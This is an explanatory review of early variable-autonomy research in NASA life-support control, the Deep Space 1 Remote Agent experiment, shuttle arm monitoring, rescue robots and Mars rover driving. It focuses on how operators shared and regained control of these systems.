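# Variable autonomy in space and urban search-and-rescue robots: early field studies and their lessons for human oversight

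## What is variable autonomy, and why did space and rescue robots need it?

A machine has variable autonomy if the division of control between it and a person can change while it is working. A rover might drive itself across a flat plain, pass the steering to an operator at the edge of a crater, and take it back on the other side. Older papers call this adjustable autonomy or sliding autonomy. Much of the early work dates from 1996 to 2007 and comes from spaceflight, where NASA was planning for long missions far from Earth, and from urban search and rescue (USAR), which involves finding and extracting people trapped in collapsed structures.

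Commands to a rover differ in how much they leave it to decide. An operator can tell it to "go straight 10 meters" and wait to see where it ends up. At an intermediate level, the operator marks a series of points on a map, known as waypoints, and the rover works out its own path from one to the next. The operator can also tell it to "find evidence of stratification in a rock" (stratification means visible layers), which leaves the rover to pick the rocks, the route and the instruments. The first and last commands come from *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, a NASA paper by Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues about how astronauts might run a base there. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes a one-point version of waypoint driving, in which the operator clicks a spot on the screen and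 the robot drives to it.

Each of these is a level of autonomy, meaning a defined division of work between operator and machine. Teleoperation is a lower level than the 10-metre command, in which a person directly controls the robot's movements from a distance, often with a joypad. Full autonomy is the highest level. Dorais and colleagues imagined ordering a rover to go out for ten days, find interesting images and soil samples and return safely, which they judged to be beyond any rover of the near future.

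In supervisory control, an operator sets goals, watches the machine pursue them and steps in when needed. An operator who has sent waypoints to a rover and now watches it follow them is working this way. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes such jobs as combining "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". They raise the out-of-the-loop problem, in which an operator who has been watching a machine instead of controlling it takes over more slowly or less well.

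A person and a machine can divide control in two ways. In traded control, a task passes wholly from one to the other, as when the rover stops at a cliff and the operator does all the driving from there. Dorais and colleagues give another example from their imagined Mars base, where the crew lift trays of wheat onto a robot, which carries them off to be harvested. In shared control, the person and the machine control parts of the same task at the same time. A crew member might steer the rover while its software limits how far it can tilt, or might work the camera while the rover carries on with its mission. Chiou and colleagues use "shared control" more narrowly, for systems that blend the operator's steering with the computer's.

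It also matters who can start a change of level. Under human-initiative control, only the operator can. Under system-initiative control, only the machine can, for example by asking for help when its wheels slip, and under mixed-initiative control, either can. Some terms have changed meaning since the older papers. *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2025) uses "adjustable autonomy" for systems in which only people change the level and "sliding autonomy" for those in which only the machine does. Dorais and colleagues used "adjustable" more broadly, to cover changes made by a user, another system or the machine itself.

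### Four meanings of "level of autonomy"

"Level" suggests a ladder, and the rover's three commands do line up on one. But Dorais and colleagues pointed out that the phrase can refer to at least four different things:

- how complex the commands are that the system can carry out (layered rocks against 10 metres);
- how many of its subsystems run automatically (driving and science instruments, or only one of the two);
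- when the system will override a person, for instance to block a command that would cause harm;
- how long it runs on its own (a year against a day).

A machine can be high on one of these and low on another. Dorais and colleagues call the household thermostat a simple autonomous system. It can run all winter without attention, so it is high on duration, but it accepts only one kind of command and controls one heater. In the reverse case, a person commands every movement of a teleoperated rover, but the rover's software has the authority to override the driver to stop it from tipping over.

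The best-known scale hides this. It goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Goodrich and Schultz (2007), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, surveyed the study of how people work with robots, and the web version of their survey, *Live Document*, gives the scale's ten steps, which run roughly as follows:

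1. The person does everything, without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of possible actions.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one action.
5. It carries out that action if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
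10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

The ten steps describe who chooses an action, who approves it and who is told about it, but not how many subsystems the computer runs or for how long. *Live Document* also cites an objection by the researchers Miller and Parasuraman, who argued that such scales work best on one subtask at a time and that a single figure for a whole system is an average. That average can mislead. If a rover drives at step 7 and reports afterwards, while a person operates its camera entirely by hand, at step 1, the average is step 4. No part of the rover works at step 4, where the computer suggests one action and waits.

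Some researchers measure autonomy by time instead. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used neglect tolerance, roughly how long an operator can leave a robot alone, to work out how much free time the operator has for other robots. This measure is close to the fourth item on Dorais and colleagues' list and has the same limit as any single number. Even so, according to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, researchers who defined autonomy precisely over the preceding two decades mostly treated it as one dimension, the degree of human involvement.

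### What pushed each field towards it

In space, the most obvious reason for variable autonomy was distance. A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to reach Mars and return. At that delay, an operator on Earth who waits for a picture after every 10-metre step could complete twelve steps, or 120 metres, in an eight-hour shift, even if the driving itself took no time. Dorais and colleagues concluded that nobody could teleoperate a rover from Earth on a long mission.

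Astronauts on Mars could control equipment there without the communication delay from Earth, but they would have little time to do it. Dorais and colleagues considered a hypothetical mission, launching in February 2014, that would keep a crew on the surface for about 600 days. One timeline gave each person seven hours a day for productive work and one hour for monitoring, inspecting, calibrating, maintaining and repairing the base. One hour looks optimistic. In a 90-day test in a closed habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center, four crew members spent about an hour and a half each day on maintenance and repair alone, even though engineers supported them around the clock and they had only a small part of a Mars base's equipment to look after. The timeline also assumed a crew of eight, but Dorais and colleagues expected four to six.

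Dorais and colleagues gave several reasons not to automate everything. The crew would have to switch off automatic control to service a machine. Some life-support sensors were too crude to replace manual sampling. A rover would reach places that were dangerous to cross or that a geologist would want to look at personally. Much of the cost of a fully autonomous system goes into handling situations it will probably never meet, so it is simpler to build one that can call a person for help. They presented two NASA control systems, 3T and Remote Agent, as ways of doing this. Their argument is an engineering forecast about a mission that has not flown, though the delay and the shortage of crew time are hard to dispute.

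Unlike space robots, rescue robots worked close to their operators, often joined to them by a cable, and signal delay hardly mattered. But the operators had a poor view. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) describes the first known use of robots in urban search and rescue, at the World Trade Center in September 2001. Most openings in the rubble were less than a metre wide, so only tracked robots the size of a shoebox could fit. Their cameras sat close to the ground and had a narrow field of view with no depth perception. The spaces were dark, so the robots carried headlights. Loose paper filled many of the spaces, and on average something blocked the camera for 18% of a run.

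The searches were also short. A robot spent an average of 6 minutes 44 seconds in a void, and the longest run lasted 24 minutes 40 seconds. Murphy expected runs of 30 minutes or less to become normal in searches for victims. On one 12-hour shift, a team searched for 13 minutes and spent most of the rest waiting. Rescuers walked away from robots that were not ready, so the teams kept them powered up and aimed to show a first picture within two minutes of a request. A tired operator working on someone else's schedule has little time to configure anything.

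These pressures call for different kinds of autonomy. A Mars rover needs to run for a long time on a few complex commands, while a rescue robot's operator needs help within seconds, such as a warning that the robot is about to roll over, or software that marks a patch of skin colour in a grey image. Murphy favoured such help and thought full autonomy was unrealistic at the time and undesirable in the near term, partly because rescue workers did not trust it. Every robot at the World Trade Center was teleoperated, and the models used on the rubble pile had no interface for computer control. The deployment is therefore good evidence that operators needed help, but it did not test whether variable autonomy would have provided it.

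Chiou and colleagues wrote in 2019 that operators still teleoperated most disaster-response robots. They attributed this to disordered surroundings, the need for human judgement about questions such as whether a victim is alive, and the caution of industries in which mistakes have serious consequences.

### Measuring performance, awareness and workload

Whether changing a robot's level of autonomy helps depends on what researchers measure. In *Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction*, Burke, Murphy and colleagues proposed outcome measures for search tasks: whether the team found a victim, how long that took, whether it missed anyone, and whether it noticed important cues such as heat or colour. They wanted to score the people using the robot rather than the robot alone, because a rescue robot is useful only if it helps someone do the job.

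Organisers of a drill know where the victims are and can count the misses, but nobody has that information in a real collapse. Murphy reports that one camera view at the World Trade Center contained three sets of remains. Task force members watched the picture repeatedly and identified one set. Others noticed the rest only later, on videotape in Florida. If performance were measured by victims found, this search would have counted as a success. Rescue workers count survivors instead, and there were none to find, so the robots' search performance was almost impossible to measure by that standard.

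Researchers use situation awareness to try to explain outcomes. The engineer Mica Endsley's standard definition has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. A rover operator perceives a dark line in the picture (level 1), understands that it is a ledge (level 2) and foresees that driving another metre will tip the rover over (level 3). No instrument measures situation awareness directly, so Burke and colleagues inferred it from what operators said. They filmed operators with two to four cameras, and trained raters coded each statement by speaker, listener, topic, grammatical form and purpose. Remarks about the robot's condition, position or surroundings counted as signs of an operator building awareness, while remarks about route and search strategy counted as signs of an operator using it.

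The method suits noisy places where nobody can stop the work to ask questions, but it will underrate a quiet operator who understands the scene well. Burke and colleagues report that operators who talked more with teammates about the goals of the task had higher awareness ratings and found the victim more often. Where the ratings come from talk, the link between talk and awareness is partly circular. The link between talk and finding the victim is more persuasive, because whether an operator found the victim can be checked independently.

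Workload is the demand that a task puts on the operator. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People rate a task on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. They also judge how much each of the six mattered, and the overall score is the average of the ratings, weighted by those judgements. According to NASA's manual, the weighting comes from an earlier version with nine subscales, whose designers wanted to reduce differences between raters.

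The questionnaire takes little effort to administer and is very widely used. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies that had used or reviewed it and judged it reliably sensitive to the changes experimenters care about. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) estimates that it appeared in nearly 10% of the 2024 papers at CHI, a large conference on human–computer interaction. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, in *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), noted gaps in the original paper, which reported a test of validity but no measure of reliability and no test of whether the six items are statistically related.

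The form has two more specific problems when used to study variable autonomy. First, the total score can hide the sources of workload. An operator under intense time pressure and another frustrated by a robot that keeps taking control may get the same score, although the remedies would differ. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues for using the full version because evaluating the sources of workload gives extra insight. Second, people usually fill in the form after the task, so a ten-second scramble when control changed hands is lost in a judgement about the whole run. An operator who never noticed a hazard may also report a light load. Pulse or other bodily signals might catch some of this, but according to the 2025 mini-review, few studies of variable autonomy on mobile manipulators (robots that both move about and handle objects) collect them.

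Researchers also disagree about where to take the measurements. Burke and colleagues held that field studies with working rescuers are the most valid, because they involve the people and conditions that matter. Chiou and colleagues stressed how much operators differ in personality, gaming experience and search habits. These differences can hide an effect unless the experimenter controls for them, which is rarely possible in a field study, and a study with five operators is unlikely to average them out.

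The main studies come from different settings. In the list below, a deployment is a real mission or emergency, an exercise is a rehearsal under realistic conditions, a competition puts teams through the same artificial course, and a laboratory study is a controlled test. Dates from 2004 on are publication dates.

- **1997, exercise:** the closed-habitat test at Johnson Space Center, with 3T running part of the life support.
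- **1999, deployment:** Remote Agent's flight experiment on the spacecraft Deep Space 1.
- **2001, deployment:** the World Trade Center response, with teleoperated robots only.
- **2002–2004, competition:** the annual rescue contests of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which drew eight, six and seven teams.
- **2004, exercise:** Burke (2004), in *Moonlight in Miami*, on five operators of teleoperated robots in a 16-hour disaster drill.
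- **2004, laboratory:** *I call shotgun!* (2004), on novices using a mixed-initiative search robot.
- **2005, laboratory:** Crandall and colleagues on neglect tolerance.
- **2019, laboratory:** Chiou and colleagues, with one simulated and one physical robot.

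## What happened when NASA put a life-support system and a spacecraft under adjustable autonomy?

In the closed-habitat exercise at Johnson Space Center in Houston, known as the Phase III test, two men and two women lived in a sealed chamber for 91 days in the autumn of 1997. Wheat in a second chamber absorbed carbon dioxide and produced enough oxygen for one of the four, and more traditional equipment regenerated oxygen for the other three. During parts of the test, an incinerator burned the crew's solid waste every four days, which used oxygen and produced more carbon dioxide for the wheat.

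The gases had to move between the crew, the wheat, the incinerator and several storage tanks. In earlier tests in the series, engineers had watched the readings at a console and adjusted the life-support controls by hand. For Phase III, a team at the center used software called 3T to control the gas transfer. The software could run day and night, but an engineer could take over part of the job.

### How a person could replace part of 3T

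The name is short for three tiers. The bottom tier consists of skills, which are small control loops connected directly to the hardware. One skill might open a valve and confirm that it opened, and another might adjust a flow of acid to hold a liquid at a set pH.

The sequencer sits above the skills and carries out procedures by switching skills on and off and checking the results. In an example from Dorais and colleagues, the sequencer turns on a heater in a cold chamber and, if the temperature does not rise, turns on a second one. The planner, at the top, decides which tasks to run over a longer period and resolves conflicts when two tasks need the same thing. In Phase III, the crops and the incinerator both needed the airlock, and the crew and the incinerator both drew on the stored oxygen.

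Tasks pass down through the tiers and results pass back up. *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003) describes the principle this relies on, cognizant failure, which requires each tier to detect that it is failing and pass the problem up. A skill that can no longer hold a tank at the right pressure reports this to the sequencer. The sequencer tries another procedure and, if nothing works, puts the equipment into a safe state. The planner can then plan around the failure.

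The team designed 3T so that a person could stand in for any tier while the others kept running. An engineer could choose the control strategies, normally the planner's job, and leave the sequencer to carry them out. An engineer could also take over from the sequencer and order individual actions. This helped even before the test began, because the team could install the skills first and do the work of the missing tiers themselves.

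It was also of practical use later, when the same group ran a water-recovery system with 3T from 2001 to 2002. The engineers in charge of the test did most of the top tier's work, while the sequencer and the skills ran the equipment.

### Taking over the oxygen transfer

Suppose that an engineer in Phase III wanted to try a different way of moving oxygen. Dorais and colleagues describe the procedure, and Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues (2002), in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, add what the software did in the meantime:

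1. The engineer switches off automatic control of the oxygen transfer. 3T goes on controlling the carbon dioxide.
2. The engineer enters commands that send the oxygen by another route. The commands go through 3T, which does not overwrite them while manual control is active.
3. 3T keeps reading the sensors. It still raises an alarm if a reading crosses a limit, and it registers the changes that the engineer makes.
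4. The engineer switches automatic control back on, and 3T carries on from the new state of the valves and tanks.

Sending manual commands through the software deals with a serious problem in handing control back to it. In *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, a paper from about 2005, Freed, Bonasso and colleagues point out that control software often cannot confirm what a person has done. If someone was supposed to open a valve by hand and forgot, the software may restart on the assumption that the valve is open. When a command goes through the software, there is a record of it. For jobs done with a wrench, which leave no such record, they suggest asking the person to confirm.

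Dorais and colleagues describe the oxygen example as something an engineer could do, without recording a particular occasion, but engineers did override the automatic controls during the test. An earlier test at the center, with one man and a chamber of wheat, had lasted only 15 days, so the team had to tune its control strategies during the much longer Phase III test. Schreckenghost and colleagues report that the team did this by temporarily suspending the automatic strategy and typing in revised actions. A suspension could cover a single procedure or a whole subsystem. Some were for safety, such as stopping the injection of carbon dioxide when people were in the plant chamber. Others were for maintenance, since sensors had to be calibrated by hand and the controls should not use a sensor's readings during calibration.

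3T could also make requests of engineers, prompting them for measurements that came only from laboratory analysis. This was a limited form of system-initiative control, although the software requested only a number and kept control of the gases.

### How much work did 3T save?

3T ran around the clock for 73 days, between 6 October and 19 December 1997. It typically needed six to eight hours of an engineer's time a week, plus six hours for each incineration and three for each planting and harvest. In previous tests, engineers had spent at least 16 hours a day at the console, in two eight-hour shifts.

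An incineration every four days added about ten and a half hours a week to the basic six to eight, and the harvests, which came every two to three weeks or so, added about one more. A week with incinerations therefore took roughly 17 to 20 hours. Compared with 112 hours, that would be a cut of more than 80%, if the two figures covered the same work. Counting only the six to eight hours makes the cut look like more than 90%.

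The two figures probably cover different work. Dorais and colleagues describe the 16 hours as time spent at the workstation for all the life-support systems, whereas the Phase III figure is for gas transfer alone. The test also recycled water, and other equipment supplied three-quarters of the crew's oxygen. No one ran the same gas-transfer system by hand for comparison. The figures support the narrower claim that moving gas between the chambers took less than three hours of an engineer's day on average, over more than ten weeks. They do not show how much the work of running the whole habitat fell.

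The hours also don't measure how hard the work was or how well the engineers understood what was going on. Schreckenghost and colleagues warned that a person who is less involved from day to day may be less aware of the system's state and may lose the skill of dealing with anomalies for lack of practice. Thronesbery and Schreckenghost (1998), in *Human Interaction Challenges for Intelligent Environmental Control Software*, describe the intended way of working as management by exception, in which people leave routine control to the software and deal with whatever is unusual. In Phase III the software sounded an alarm in the control room when someone was needed.

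According to Schreckenghost and colleagues, the engineers maintained their situation awareness by checking on the system three or four times a day. Nobody tested whether these checks kept them aware of the system's state, for example by asking an engineer between checks what the oxygen level was and where it was heading.

The later water-recovery test suggests what such checks can miss. The system was larger, with about 200 sensors and actuators, and turned waste water donated by volunteers into drinking water. According to Freed and colleagues, 3T ran it unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours, or 98.75% of the time. But about every six weeks, faulty data from the centre's computer network stopped the sequencer from communicating with the skills, and this always seemed to happen after the last check of the night.

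At the start of the water test, the engineers insisted that someone stay overnight to watch the controls. After three months, they let the system run alone. Freed and colleagues take this as evidence that people had learned to trust it. That seems fair, though no crew depended on the water, so a mistake would have ruined the test without killing anyone. During the same period, engineers wanted commands for everything from a single pump to a whole subsystem, and Freed and colleagues think having these commands helped build that trust.

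One particularly well-thought-out override was for flushing the tubes of the biological water processor. Engineers sometimes had to do this by hand, which lowered the pressure and set off an automatic shutdown. The team added a switch to indicate that a flush was under way. For the next 20 minutes, the software still gave the low-pressure warning but did not shut anything down. The protection then came back on automatically, so the processor would not stay unprotected if an engineer forgot to restore it.

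### An assistant for the shuttle's arm

3T could also leave all control to a person and follow along. NASA used it this way on two space shuttle flights, STS-80 in November 1996 and STS-82 in February 1997. Flight controllers on the ground normally checked that the astronauts operating the shuttle's robotic arm followed each procedure correctly. The software, called the RMS Assistant after the arm's official name, the Remote Manipulator System, was meant to take over some of that checking.

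The software ran on the ground and read the data that the shuttle sent down. It looked for signs that the astronauts had begun each procedure, then compared their steps with the expected ones. Dorais and colleagues report that it kept track of the crew's progress even when the radio link dropped out or the crew skipped a procedure. The data were messy because they came from real flights. But the crew did not know about the software, so it could neither help nor hinder them, and the trial shows only that a computer could keep track of what they were doing.

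In spring 1997 the team showed astronauts a fuller version on a simulator, with teleoperated, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. The astronauts liked it, but the shuttle's electronics would not be ready for autonomous operation for some time, so they asked the team to develop the teleoperated version. After a year of work, that version could display the current list of tasks, the expected switch settings and a three-dimensional view of the arm.

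### Remote Agent

NASA's second system, Remote Agent, had to work where engineers couldn't walk over to a faulty pump, as they could in Houston. It flew on Deep Space 1, an uncrewed spacecraft that NASA launched in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies. In May 1999, Remote Agent took control of several of the spacecraft's systems, including the engine and the camera. This was a deployment on a working spacecraft, though the faults it was supposed to handle were simulated.

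Operators normally control a spacecraft with a list of exactly timed commands, but Remote Agent accepted goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the project's validation report, lists the only two goals in its mission file: spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's position, and run the ion engine for no more than 12 hours. Three main pieces of software turned these goals into action.

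The planner filled in everything that a goal left out. The spacecraft had to photograph asteroids to work out its position, so the planner queried the navigation software for which asteroids to use and scheduled the pictures. It added a turn whenever the camera would otherwise point the wrong way. It also kept the total power used by the engine, the camera and everything else within what the solar panels could supply. The planner was slow, taking between 50 and 90 minutes to produce a plan.

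The executive carried out the plan by breaking each task into commands, sending them at the right moment and keeping several tasks going at once. It also maintained the conditions that tasks required. For example, if a task needed the camera on and the camera went off, the executive would try to turn it on again.

The diagnosis module, called Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of how the hardware should behave. For example, if the executive ordered a switch to close and the current did not change, the switch might be stuck or the sensor might be broken. Livingstone looked for the most likely combination of working and failed parts that fitted all the readings, then proposed a repair. If no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby state and requested a new plan that allowed for the broken part.

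Dorais and colleagues list four ways in which the ground could share control with Remote Agent:

- Operators send a traditional list of timed commands.
- Operators send commands with conditions attached, and Remote Agent carries out repairs if something fails.
- Remote Agent follows a plan while also carrying out commands from the ground.
- Remote Agent makes and carries out its own plans with no contact from the ground.

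The validation report has a finer scale with six levels of autonomy. For example, it distinguishes a plan that people write in full for the executive to run from one in which they leave gaps for the onboard planner to fill. The team meant to increase autonomy gradually, starting with a 12-hour run using a plan written on the ground to build confidence, then moving to a six-day run with onboard planning.

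Either ground controllers or the spacecraft's ordinary fault-protection software could also disable Remote Agent entirely with a single command. All messages between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft went through one small program, so the spacecraft could cut Remote Agent off cleanly. According to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999), this did a lot to persuade the Deep Space 1 managers that they could regain control of their spacecraft.

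The off switch also made testing easier, because with it in place Remote Agent could endanger the spacecraft only by using too much memory, computing time or radio capacity, or by sending a bad command. The team forced Remote Agent to overuse each resource to see what happened, and asked engineers to read the commands it produced in the planned scenarios.

### What the testing covered

The team tested Remote Agent heavily, but mostly on cheaper simulators because the most realistic test equipment was in high demand. They ran only ten tests in four weeks on one of the two best testbeds. Some of the simulators could skip through idle time and finish the six-day scenario in under an hour.

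Much of the effort went into the models of the spacecraft, and the planner gave the most trouble. Its testers had assumed that a spacecraft turn would last at most 20 minutes, but some took more than an hour. In March 1999 the Deep Space 1 managers asked for changes that forced the team to compress the six-day experiment into two days, and the planner sometimes could not find a plan for the tighter schedule in the time available. A fault could require a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in those two days. The testers tried 88 of these times, mostly near points where the shape of the plan would change, and estimated from the results that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of all possible times. They wrote a backup procedure for such a failure.

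Bernard and colleagues say they gave less attention to the executive's own code, apart from the models it used, because they expected any faults there to show up while they tested everything else.

As the flight approached, the team also became more reluctant to fix the bugs they found. Every fix changed software that had already passed its tests, and there was little time to test it again. A review board turned down 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. It often preferred to fly with a known bug and plan the experiment to avoid it.

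### The engine that did not switch off

Deep Space 1 had an unrelated fault on 6 May, and recovering from it used up much of the time set aside for the experiment. The managers agreed to skip the 12-hour run, which was meant to be the cautious first step of a gradual approach, and go straight to the more important two-day run. Bernard and colleagues read this as a sign of confidence in Remote Agent, but it was also the only way to fit the two-day run in.

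Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May, at about 11 a.m. in California. Its developers began to worry almost at once, because a simple graph on the ground showed the planner searching for a plan by a different path from the one it had taken in rehearsal the day before. The cause was that the spacecraft had a different asteroid file from the one on the ground, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem, which it solved correctly. Bernard and colleagues admit that their unease was much like that of the critics who had objected to onboard planning.

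Remote Agent handled the first simulated fault well. When the camera appeared to be stuck on, Remote Agent tried several times to turn it off and then made a new plan that allowed for the extra power use. It turned the spacecraft, photographed the asteroids and started the ion engine.

At about seven on Tuesday morning, the operators realised that Remote Agent had not switched the engine off when it should have. The plan seemed to have stopped, but data from the spacecraft showed that Remote Agent was still running, and the spacecraft was in no danger.

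The operators could have used the off switch, but it would have destroyed the evidence. *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999), written by one of Deep Space 1's managers, explains that they avoided anything that might interfere with a diagnosis. The executive could take simple commands directly, so they sent several to find out what state it was in. Each answer took more than 13 minutes because the signal had to travel to the spacecraft and back. They stopped the experiment late that afternoon, about 29 hours after it had begun. A backup command, which Remote Agent had issued when it started the engine, shut the engine down.

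By then they had found the cause. The executive ran as several threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side. Two of the threads shared some information, and the programmers had left out a critical section there, a stretch of code that only one thread can enter at a time. Usually this made no difference, but if the threads reached that point in the wrong order, each would wait forever for a signal from the other, which is called a deadlock. According to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission, the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the problem.

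The press release also gives Remote Agent much of the credit for the diagnosis, and quotes one of its developers as saying that it supplied a list of possible reasons for the bug. The validation report suggests instead that Remote Agent was easy for engineers to diagnose. In that account, the engineers work out from the stream of messages that the plan has stopped in some unforeseen way, and rule out the possibility that Remote Agent had abandoned it or merely failed to send one command. Livingstone could not diagnose the fault because its models covered components such as switches, sensors and thrusters, and the fault was in the executive's own code.

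Even so, one of the ground displays, which showed the plan's progress as coloured timelines, was unreliable. The team had built it for debugging and had not designed it to handle missing data, so when some messages failed to arrive, it showed the plan's progress incorrectly. Operators who relied on it alone could have been badly misled. Bernard and colleagues list this as a fault to correct, but they did not measure what the operators believed or how long anyone took to notice that the engine was still running.

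### A new plan, but no new code

About 70% of the experiment's objectives were complete when it stopped. The team spent about ten hours overnight designing and testing a six-hour scenario to cover the rest. They also wrote a patch for the deadlock. On Wednesday they took both to the Deep Space 1 managers, who accepted the scenario but refused the patch because it had not been tested enough.

The managers chose to fly with the bug because the patch would have changed the code that handled all of Remote Agent's goals, while the scenario only gave it new goals, which it was built to accept. They judged that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours because it had never appeared on the ground, although that had also been true on Monday, before it occurred in flight. They were better protected this time because everyone knew what a deadlock would look like and the team had a procedure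 for completing most of the objectives if it happened again.

On Friday 21 May the deadlock did not return, but as the ion engine was starting, a message about its state was lost between the spacecraft's ordinary software and Remote Agent. This left Remote Agent with incorrect information about the engine. Nayak and colleagues say that it correctly stopped sending the start-up commands, since it had no confirmation that the previous step had worked. The team already knew that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages. Repeating each reading at intervals would have solved the problem, but they had decided that this was beyond the scope of an experiment. When Bernard and colleagues wrote their report the next year, nobody had found out why the message was lost.

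The error was harmless, and Remote Agent then handled three more simulated faults. It restarted an electronics unit that had stopped responding, recognised that a sensor had failed rather than the device it was measuring, and switched to other thrusters when one appeared to be stuck. By then it had met all its objectives, after 35 hours of flight.

The objectives were abilities to demonstrate, such as making a plan on board or recovering from a failure, so a run could meet them even if it broke down halfway. Remote Agent handled all four faults that its makers had prepared, but resolved neither of the two that nobody had prepared, both of which were in software. The sample is small, but it is a good argument for the low-level commands and detailed message stream, which let people take over the diagnosis when onboard diagnosis failed.

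Model checking, a method that works through all the possible states of a program's design, might also have caught the deadlock before launch. Freed and colleagues recount that in 1997 researchers applied it to another part of the executive and found several errors of the same general kind, which testing had missed. A later study concluded that with more automated tools, model checking would very likely have found the deadlock that stopped the flight.

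### Why mission managers still said no

Remote Agent won NASA some publicity but had few successors. About six years later, Freed and colleagues wrote that spacecraft still rarely used software of this kind. The group came from three NASA centres and included people from both the 3T and Remote Agent teams. They considered even the successes partial. Remote Agent was originally meant to run Deep Space 1 for the whole mission, but NASA cut this back to partial control for a short, non-critical period. A similar experiment on the satellite EO-1 had to wait until the satellite had finished its main work.

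They did not think the managers were unreasonable. Software that makes complex choices is hard to inspect and predict. It usually comes either from researchers, who need to publish something new and may not write code to flight standards, or from a team building it for one mission, so that mission is the first to use it. An airliner's automation goes through long flight tests, and pilots on board can take over in a moment. A spacecraft's automation has neither safeguard, and missions are too rare for it to build up much of a record.

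They proposed variable autonomy in response. A manager who would not accept an onboard planner might let the software adjust the timing of commands that people had written. If that went well, the manager could let it reorder the commands, then choose between methods of reaching a goal, and eventually choose among the goals. Each step makes the spacecraft more adaptable and less predictable, and the manager can stop at any of them. Their main evidence that trust grows this way is the water-recovery test, which involved one system and one group of engineers, who could inspect it in person whenever they liked.

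Some of the 3T team then tried building on NASA's written procedures, which the agency already trusted. International Space Station crews and flight controllers carry out these detailed lists of steps by hand. In *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures* (2008), Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues describe software that gives every step one of three settings. A person carries out a manual step, the computer carries out an automated step, and for a consent step the computer waits for approval before it acts. If the person refuses, the computer stops the whole procedure.

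Only a person can change the settings, and flight rules limit which steps can be automatic. The procedure contains instructions for both the person and the computer, so changing a setting does not alter it, and NASA does not have to certify it again. This avoids the problem that the Deep Space 1 managers had with the patch, where any change to the software meant another round of tests. However, it sacrifices some flexibility because the user chooses the settings before the procedure starts, so control passes back and forth between person and computer only at points fixed in advance.

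The team tried the software on a detailed simulation of the station's power system, in which a switch had tripped and cut off the equipment beyond it. They ran the repair procedure once with all 16 steps manual and once with eight of them automated, and the procedure worked both times. The partly automated run seemed faster, mainly because nobody had to hunt through display pages for the right reading, but the team called this evidence anecdotal and gave no times. They also used the software with Centaur, a humanoid robot on a wheeled base, over a delay of five to ten seconds. The software prompted the operator when a manual step was due and tracked what the robot had finished. The team thought this improved the operator's situation awareness, but they did not measure it.

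## How much of the driving did planetary rover teams hand over?

Drivers on Earth usually send a Mars rover one list of commands a day, in the morning. At the end of the day the rover sends back pictures, which they use to plan the next drive. They can't steer in between, so they have to decide in advance how much of the drive to prescribe. They can spell out every movement, name a destination and let the rover find its own way around obstacles, or prescribe the part of the route they can see in the pictures and leave the rest to the rover.

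Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone (2007), in *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, describe the choice of how much driving to hand over to Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004. All three planned drives for the rovers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, so their account is firsthand.

### Steering live on the Moon

Light takes only about a second to reach the Moon, so a person on Earth can steer a lunar rover while watching the picture from its camera. The Soviet Union drove its Lunokhod rovers more than 40 kilometres this way in the 1970s. In safeguarded teleoperation, a form of shared control, the person still steers, but software on the rover examines the ground ahead and can override a command that would lead into an obstacle.

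Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried safeguarded teleoperation outdoors on Earth, so their trials count as exercises. Krotkov, Simmons and colleagues (1996), in *Safeguarded Teleoperation for Lunar Rovers*, report a 10-kilometre drive in which the safeguards worked even with malicious drivers at the controls. Malicious drivers are a better test than careful ones, who might finish the drive without needing the safeguards.

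The team made the controller 18 times faster and doubled the accuracy of the rover's dead reckoning, its estimate of its position from its own movements. They also had trouble merging terrain maps, and worked around this by having the software assess areas of ground instead of individual paths.

In *Field Trials of a Prototype Lunar Rover under Multi-Sensor Safeguarded Teleoperation Control*, Krotkov, Hebert and colleagues (1997) added a laser that scanned the ground one metre in front of the rover four times a second. It missed no obstacles and raised few false alarms. The whole system covered 43 kilometres of Moon-like terrain with 0.8 failures per kilometre, or about 34 in all. Whether that rate is good enough depends on what a failure involves, since a single rollover that someone could set right by hand in a field trial could end a mission on the Moon.

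### What each way of driving cost on Mars

The signal delay to Mars makes steering by joystick impractical, as Maimone noted in *Planetary Rover Systems* (2009). Spirit and Opportunity had several other ways to drive, and the table gives the top speed for each method in metres per hour, from Biesiadecki and colleagues.

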